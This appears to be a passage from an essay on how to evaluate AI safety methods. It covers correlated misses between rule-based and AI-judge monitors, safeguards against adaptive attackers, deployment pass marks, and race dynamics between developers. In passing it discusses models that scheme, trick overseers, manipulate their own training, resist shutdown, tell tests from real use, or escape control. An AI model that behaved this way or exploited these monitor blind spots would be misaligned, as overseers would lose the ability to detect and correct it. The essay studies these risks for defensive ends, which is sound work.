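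*Evaluate the Stack, Not the Layer* (Yang, 2026) measured how often different safety checks miss the same dangerous actions by AI agents, such as deleting a database. One check was a set of 174 fixed rules that look for patterns in an action's text. The others were AI models acting as judges. The table covers 560 actions that the checks should have blocked.

| Pair of checks | Misses when tested separately | Both miss, if independent | Both miss, measured |
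|---|---|---|---|
| Two AI judges | 10.5% and 10.5% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Rules and an AI judge | 13.4% and 10.5% | 1.4% | 1.3% |

Yang also added a fourth check, either the rule layer or the remaining judge, to each possible group of three judges. The rules caught 86 actions that the groups had missed, while the remaining judge caught only 22, although the rules and the judges were about equally accurate alone. These figures are totals over the four groups and count an action passed to a human reviewer as missed. If such actions count as caught, the totals are 31 and 21. Adding more rules cut the rule layer's misses by 20 per cent but caught nothing more that the judges had missed.

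This supports Dung and Mai's advice to look for methods that fail in different conditions, but it doesn't show that fixed rules are a good defence against a clever system. Nobody in the experiment was trying to get past the checks, and the rules missed 53 per cent on a set of actions they weren't written for.

Alotaibi and Ahmed tested seven safeguards against attackers who adapted to them. The strongest blocked almost every attack, so they also tested the other six without it. Together, the six let through 57 per cent of attacks, compared with 65 per cent for the best of them alone. Based on tests of each safeguard separately, the researchers would have expected 47 per cent. None of the four pairs of safeguards they tested let through fewer attacks than its stronger member did alone. Even the strongest safeguard let through 19 per cent of one kind of attack, though only 3 per cent of another.

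Using models from different developers seems to help less than using different kinds of check. Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, studied pairs of models judging whether claims were true. If the two have error rates *p*₁ and *p*₂ on false claims, and their errors have correlation *ρ*, then:

chance that both accept a false claim = *p*₁*p*₂ + *ρ*√(*p*₁(1 − *p*₁)*p*₂(1 − *p*₂))

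The first term is the chance we would get if their errors were independent, and the second is the effect of correlation. Gorbett and colleagues used simple detectors that read models' internal activity, and found that pairing models from different families lowered the correlation from 0.36 to 0.26. But the share of false claims that both accepted fell only from 9.8 to 8.9 per cent, and with another type of detector it rose slightly. Differences in accuracy mattered more, so a very inaccurate method may add little even if its mistakes differ from those of the other methods.

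Testing methods in pairs can also underestimate how often they all fail together. Suppose methods A and B each fail half the time, independently, and method C fails exactly when A and B have the same result. Every pair is then independent, but all three fail together a quarter of the time instead of an eighth. *When Does Combining Language Models Help?* (Chen, 2026) reports a similar pattern among 67 models tested on 330 mathematics problems. All the models failed on 17 of the problems (5.2 per cent), while the correlations between pairs predicted about 2.3 per cent. That is a small number of problems, and they come from mathematics rather than alignment. Still, they act like the shared cause in the earlier example, since no method of choosing among the models' answers could have got them right.

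### A failure that every test leaves out

These experiments can measure a shared cause of failure only if it sometimes occurs in the tests. In the earlier example, suppose the shared cause never occurs with today's models. Researchers would find that each of the three methods fails 30 per cent of the time and all three fail together 2.7 per cent of the time, as expected if the failures were independent. But if there is a 20 per cent chance that the shared cause applies to a future system, the chance that all three fail on that system is still 22 per cent, and more tests on today's models would only make researchers more confident in the 2.7 per cent figure.

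Dung and Mai say that their list of seven failure modes isn't exhaustive, so a failure mode missing from it could defeat every technique they considered. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues, 2026) describes a similar risk in the evidence for safety. In its example, ten papers each suggest that the next AI system isn't scheming, but all rely on the same theory of how AI agents behave. If that theory is wrong, all ten could mislead us. Correlations between results can also change suddenly. If a new system learns to manipulate its own training, every result that relied on it being unable to do so becomes unreliable at the same moment.

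Shared failures are even harder to notice when people can't check the answers. Gorbett and colleagues partly solve this by asking two models about a claim and its opposite, such as whether 61 is larger than 72 and whether it is smaller. If both models accept both claims, they have certainly made a mistake together, and we can count such cases without knowing the truth. But the test can't distinguish two models that are consistently wrong from two that are right, so it reveals less as models get better at avoiding contradictions.

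One way to prepare for an unlisted failure is to choose layers with as little in common as possible. Dung and Mai left monitoring and governance out of their analysis but consider them promising additions because both work so differently from training methods.

They also suggest keeping some methods in reserve. If AI systems begin to resist being shut down, for example, developers could switch to a form of training meant to produce agents that don't resist. A reserve method doesn't have to be compatible with the methods already in use, so it can be very different from them. But someone has to pay to develop it before anyone knows whether it will be needed, and developers have to notice that the current methods are failing while they can still switch.

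## What a top rank can justify

A company that has compared its safety methods still has to decide what to do with the one that looks best. Philosophers who accept van Fraassen's objection face a similar question about the best explanation. Dellsén calls their replies "revisionary" because they change the inference instead of disputing the objection. Some require the best explanation to meet an extra condition before anyone believes it. Others keep the comparison as it is and draw a weaker conclusion from it.

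### A winner that is also good

Iranzo thinks a hypothesis is justified by how well it meets criteria that don't involve comparing it with rivals. Scientists sometimes have only one explanation for a set of facts and reasonably believe it because it is a good one.

Iranzo takes three of these criteria from the philosopher Paul Thagard. An explanation is better if it accounts for different kinds of facts, needs few extra assumptions, and resembles explanations that work elsewhere. Iranzo adds that a good explanation shouldn't force us to give up much of what we already believe. To illustrate the first criterion, suppose we guess that a man in a black suit and white collar is a Catholic priest. Seeing him in the same clothes every morning doesn't strengthen the guess, but learning that he knows Latin does, because that is a new kind of fact.

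According to this reply, we may believe the best explanation only if it meets the general criteria to some extent and does well by the standards of its own field. Iranzo admits to offering no argument that explanations meeting the criteria tend to be true. An explanation could do well on all of them and still be far from the truth.

It is also hard to say how good is good enough. In Davey's example, you wake up to a filthy kitchen and angrily blame the one of your two roommates you are on bad terms with, without considering the other. Your accusation is plausible, since anyone can leave a mess, and you haven't thought of a rival to it, so it would meet a low standard. But if we raise the standard until only hypotheses we are already justified in believing can meet it, the comparison becomes redundant.

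That is awkward for someone defending inference to the best explanation, but it needn't worry an AI company. A method that meets a demanding enough safety standard is fit to use whatever its rank. The company can use a ranking, perhaps by cost, to choose among the methods that pass. If none passes, a top rank does not justify deploying a method.

### Setting a pass mark

A useful pass mark specifies a harm, a probability and a period, such as "less than a one in a million chance per year of causing a thousand deaths." "Industry-leading safety" is only another ranking and specifies none of these.

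The acceptable probability of harm depends on how bad the harm would be and what risks people accept from other technologies. Aviation regulators require any failure that would destroy a large passenger aircraft to be "extremely improbable", which they take to mean about one in a billion per hour of flight. If several AI systems are in use, regulators also have to divide the total acceptable risk among them. For example, if a society would accept a one in 100,000 chance of disaster a year from ten similar systems combined, it can allow each a chance of about one in a million.

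The computer scientist Stuart Russell has argued that AI systems need to become millions of times safer. A relative improvement that large makes sense as a requirement only if there is an absolute limit on acceptable risk. If the present risk of catastrophe were 10 per cent and the most we should accept were one in a hundred million, systems would have to become ten million times safer. A method that made them a thousand times safer would be an extraordinary advance, probably far ahead of its rivals, but would still leave the risk 10,000 times too high.

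Existing rules mostly do not specify a probability. California's 2025 law on frontier AI defines a catastrophic risk partly as one involving more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than a billion dollars of damage, from a single incident. It lets companies set their own thresholds for dangerous capabilities. The European Union's 2025 code of practice asks signatories to define tiers of risk and say which they will accept. OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which leaves someone at the company to judge what is sufficient.

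Numbers are lacking partly because small probabilities are very hard to demonstrate. If a system gets through *n* independent trials without a failure, we can be 95 per cent confident that its failure rate is below about 3/*n*. Showing a rate below one in a million therefore takes about three million trials without a failure. The trials also have to resemble real use, which they don't if the model can tell the two apart.

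A safety case can supply an argument where testing can't provide enough evidence, but the argument may be wrong. Suppose the argument has a 1 per cent chance of containing a fatal mistake, and the system would have a 10 per cent chance of causing a disaster if the argument did contain one. The risk is then at least one in a thousand, even if the argument's conclusion is that the risk is one in a million.

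So a company has to base its pass mark on either a benchmark score or the chance of a catastrophe, and neither is satisfactory. A benchmark score can be measured, but its link to safety is uncertain, much like Iranzo's link between good explanations and true ones. People care about the chance of a catastrophe, but nobody can measure it well. A sensible compromise is to use several measurable requirements, state the argument that connects them to the chance of a catastrophe, and treat a missing argument as a fail.

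### Why a pass can expire

Suppose an AI agent has a one-in-a-billion chance of making a disastrous mistake each time it acts. If it acts a thousand times a day, the chance of at least one disastrous mistake in a year is about 0.04 per cent. A more capable successor may be useful enough to act a million times a day. At the same failure rate per action, its yearly chance is about 31 per cent.

A stronger system can usually do more damage with each mistake, so the acceptable failure rate should fall as capability rises. A method could therefore have the same failure rate on a weaker and a stronger system but be acceptable only for the weaker one.

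The evidence may also become unreliable. One researcher told Mills that models smarter than people would be able to trick them, and that "many of the schemes that we've had at work up until now" would then be useless.

The standard might also need to test for more than alignment. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) quotes OpenAI's Sam Altman and Greg Brockman warning that even a perfectly aligned AI system could be beyond human control if it were vastly beyond human understanding. If they are right, a company could pass every alignment test without showing that people would remain in charge. A pass should therefore cover only stated capabilities and a stated amount of use, and lapse when a new model exceeds either.

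### Waiting for the ranking to settle

Another way to revise the inference is to allow it only late in an inquiry. In *Explanatory Consolidation* (2021), Dellsén argues that an explanation becomes good enough gradually, as evidence accumulates and attempts to find a better one fail. In 1819 physicists already thought Fresnel's wave theory explained light better than its rivals. But as Davey recounts from that paper, many leading physicists remained suspicious of it for most of the 1820s, partly because they wondered whether some theory nobody had thought of could do as well.

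On Davey's own version, we are justified in believing a hypothesis if we are justified in believing that it is the best of all the *easily available* explanations. These include explanations that we would think of after calming down, or could get by asking a friend who is a physicist. The explanation that the other roommate was guilty was easily available, so the angry accusation fails this condition. Ancient Greek astronomers, by contrast, couldn't easily have come up with general relativity.

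This might still seem to allow too much. Suppose you search a strange forest for Bigfoot and find nothing. You think of every reasonable explanation, and "there is no Bigfoot here" ranks highest. But you keep coming across plants and animals you have never seen before, so it seems too early to believe that explanation.

Davey agrees, and argues that it is also too early to believe that "no Bigfoot" is the best explanation. Tomorrow you might discover an animal that can flee faster than any you know, which would make "Bigfoot is avoiding me" much more plausible. To be justified in calling an explanation the best, you need reason to expect it to stay the best as more evidence comes in, and until you have that reason, you have only a conjecture.

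But this reply makes its premise about as hard to establish as its conclusion. Davey accepts that a sceptic about scientific theories can agree with the rule and still deny that scientists are ever in a position to use it.

It also works less well for plans, since even the best possible plan may be inadequate. After centuries of building perpetual motion machines, engineers might know which design runs longest and have excellent reason to think no easily available design will ever beat it, but that machine would still eventually stop.

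Still, a ranking that hasn't settled is a poor guide even to which method is best, so we should ask whether alignment research is mature enough for its rankings to be reliable. We could check whether rankings carry over from one generation of models to the next, how often a new proposal has gone straight to the top, and whether new models still surprise the people who build them. New models clearly do, since Mills reports that recent breakthroughs have shocked researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic.

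### Worth pursuing

The American philosopher Charles Sanders Peirce, who named abduction, drew a more modest conclusion from it. He thought that if a hypothesis would make a surprising fact unsurprising, we have reason to *suspect* that it is true. Dellsén considers a "Peircean" version of the inference an elegant way to avoid the bad-lot objection. A suspicion is a reason to run a test, which can be worth running even if every hypothesis on the list is false.

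Peirce also thought that researchers should consider how much money, time and effort a test would take. An unlikely hypothesis can be worth testing first if the test would take only an afternoon.

In *Progress and Its Problems* (1977), the philosopher of science Larry Laudan distinguished accepting a research tradition from pursuing it. Roughly, scientists should accept the tradition that has solved the most important problems so far, but may pursue another that is solving problems faster. A physicist can therefore work on a new theory while relying on an old one in the laboratory. Similarly, an AI company can train this year's models with human feedback while funding research on Scientist AI.

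This reply is the easiest to apply to alignment. A proposal is worth pursuing if the value of success times its probability exceeds the cost of the research, and if the research is safe. Nobody has to believe that the proposal will work. Safety is a separate condition because some alignment research also makes models more capable, or requires building the dangerous system to study it.

More ideas qualify than there is money to fund, and Laudan's test of recent progress favours problems where progress is easy to measure. Rank isn't a reliable guide either, because the best proposal may already have plenty of researchers. If 500 researchers work on the leading method and five work on another that is a third as likely to succeed, the next researcher may well do more good by joining the five.

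A grant can also begin to look like an endorsement. People who have spent ten years and a lot of money on a method will want to use it.

### The same 15 per cent, twice

Suppose the best available method has a 15 per cent chance of being adequate for a powerful new system, and a foundation could spend $10 million investigating it. The research will be worth $500 million if the method is adequate. Otherwise, the money is lost.

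A company could instead deploy the system now and rely on the method. That would bring $50 billion in benefits if the method is adequate and do $1,000 billion of damage if it isn't.

| Decision | Net gain if adequate | Loss if inadequate | Expected result | Chance needed to break even |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Research grant | $490 million | $10 million | +$65 million | 2% |
| Deployment | $50 billion | $1,000 billion | −$842.5 billion | 95.2% |

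The foundation should pay for the research and the company should not deploy, even if they agree completely about the method. The grant would still make sense if the 15 per cent were an overestimate, as the top estimate on a list tends to be, as long as the true figure was above 2 per cent.

Now suppose the research takes two years, which reduces the benefits of deployment to $45 billion, and ends in a test that always passes an adequate method but also passes an inadequate one 5 per cent of the time. If the method passes, its chance of being adequate rises from 15 to about 78 per cent. The company still shouldn't deploy, because it now needs a chance of about 95.7 per cent. A pass would justify deployment only if the test passed fewer than about one in 126 inadequate methods.

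These calculations assume that we can put a number on how bad a disaster would be. If the disaster could kill everyone, the break-even chance of success rises very close to 100 per cent. Many of the people who would die would have had no say in the decision.

### None of these yet

In the example, the company's best choice is to wait, but a ranking of methods doesn't include waiting. "None of these yet" belongs on the list as an option with its own drawbacks and risks.

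Staff at the leading companies are now debating this option. According to Mills, they have argued over whether to release new frontier models, keep them for internal use, or not train them at all. An Anthropic spokesperson told Mills that keeping a model internal doesn't make it safe. Unreleased models were behind some of the industry's worst incidents, including a hack of the AI company Hugging Face, so a pass mark applied only to public release would have come too late to prevent them.

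In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, wants to slow down but considers a pause infeasible and undesirable. He argues that authoritarian states must not build AI first and that the benefits are great, and he believes it is possible to build AI safely. He adds that "if we ever came to believe differently, we would stop". This condition is absolute but weak, because someone could believe that safe AI is possible while thinking that every method proposed so far is inadequate.

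Amodei also describes Anthropic's founding purpose partly by comparison. The company would build AI carefully, prompt others to copy its practices in a "Race to the Top", and so make the overall risk lower than if it didn't exist. Reducing the risk from 50 to 40 per cent would meet that aim. Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic's "top" is still "woefully inadequate", so the race is not worthwhile if it also speeds up the arrival of superintelligence. Whether Mowshowitz is right depends on how safe Anthropic's practices are in absolute terms, which a comparison with other companies can't establish.

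Amodei's proposed legislation comes closer to a pass mark. It would require risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies, and it would limit how fast AI can improve itself. VandeHei and Allen report that this limit would make companies wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one, and that Amodei also suggests letting the government block training or releases.

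Anthropic has started with a shorter wait. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it won't use the model for research that makes future models more capable. The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put 'speed limit' on AI* (2026) reports that this wait could grow. The company has also delayed the first stage of training its next model by six weeks.

Häggström (2026), in *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, compares AI development to driving through thick fog near the Grand Canyon at 90 kilometres an hour. In this analogy, the driver ought to stop, but Amodei's first essay seemed to propose slowing to 50, and the 14-day wait looks more like slowing to 85. The length of the wait matters less than the conditions for ending it. Fourteen days would be useful if a failed test during that time kept the model out of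 research, but a wait that ends automatically only delays the model's use there.

In *People must remain in control of the future*, OpenAI argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would have to show that they have sufficient safeguards before crossing each new threshold of capability. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested perplexity as a shared measure, as Stanciuc (2026) reports in *OpenAI's chief scientist calls for industry-wide limits on AI models*. Perplexity measures how well a language model predicts text, so regulators could use it to see when a model is nearing a threshold, but not to judge whether the safeguards are sufficient. Downes (2026), in a commentary also titled *People must remain in control of the future*, calls the proposal a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. That would be fair if the companies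 could decide for themselves which safeguards are sufficient.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's council on science and technology, calls Amodei's plan "regulatory capture". According to VandeHei and Allen, he argues that big companies can absorb the fixed costs of complying, especially if they sell a single family of models, but that the rules wouldn't work at all for the many small custom models that businesses use. He had told CBS News in September that fears about AI were "becoming a panic" (*It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*).

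The cost argument is a good reason to apply expensive tests only above a certain level of capability, where few small companies operate. VandeHei and Allen note that safety advocates also worry about small models, particularly ones that people can download and modify, so an exemption would carry some risk. But the cost of the tests isn't evidence that a frontier model is safe enough without them. Sacks's suspicion also suggests that companies that help set the pass mark have an interest in setting it where their own models pass, which is a reason to have somebody else set it.

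### When rivals won't wait

Waiting does harm if people die of diseases that AI could have cured. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026), Amodei recalls that his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later, and predicts that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. Suppose a powerful system would save a million lives a year but would kill a billion people if its alignment failed. A two-year delay would mean two million more deaths, but it would be worth it if it reduced the chance of failure by more than 0.2 percentage points.

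That calculation assumes that nobody else deploys a dangerous system in the meantime. Suppose our company's method has a 0.15 chance of being adequate and a rival's has a 0.10 chance. For simplicity, we ignore the benefits of AI and assume that no disaster occurs if both companies wait. The table shows the chance of avoiding disaster.

| Situation | Our company deploys | Our company waits |
|---|---|---|
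| The rival will deploy unless we do so first | 0.15 | 0.10 |
| The same, but with a 20% chance that the rival waits if we do | 0.15 | 0.28 |
| The rival will deploy whatever we do, and the methods fail independently | 0.015 | 0.10 |

Only the first row supports deploying, and it rests on the strong assumptions that the rival certainly won't wait and that our deployment would stop theirs. Waiting is better if there is more than about a 5.6 per cent chance that the rival would wait too. With methods this poor, a small chance of mutual restraint is worth more than a small advantage in safety. If the two methods had chances of 0.9 and 0.6, we should wait only if the rival was at least 75 per cent likely to do the same. So we can't decide whether to race from the ranking of the two methods alone, even when a rival is close behind.

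Some evidence suggests that rivals might wait. VandeHei and Allen report that Altman backed Amodei's September call within hours, that Elon Musk and Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis supported its direction, and that the companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House later that month. They add that eleven weeks after the call there were still no new laws and no real enforcement. Mowshowitz summarises Amodei as saying that the United States has other ways to slow China down and enough of a lead to take reasonable precautions.

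Relative rank is enough to justify choosing a method when the choice is forced. This means that waiting is impossible or at least as bad as the worst method on the list, the methods require similar resources, and choosing one doesn't create a danger that wouldn't otherwise exist. Suppose an AI system has already escaped, and its operators have time to try only one of two ways to shut it down. They should try the one more likely to work. They can make that choice without knowing whether its chance of success is 15 per cent or 90, but they would need to know this to decide whether to start evacuating people.
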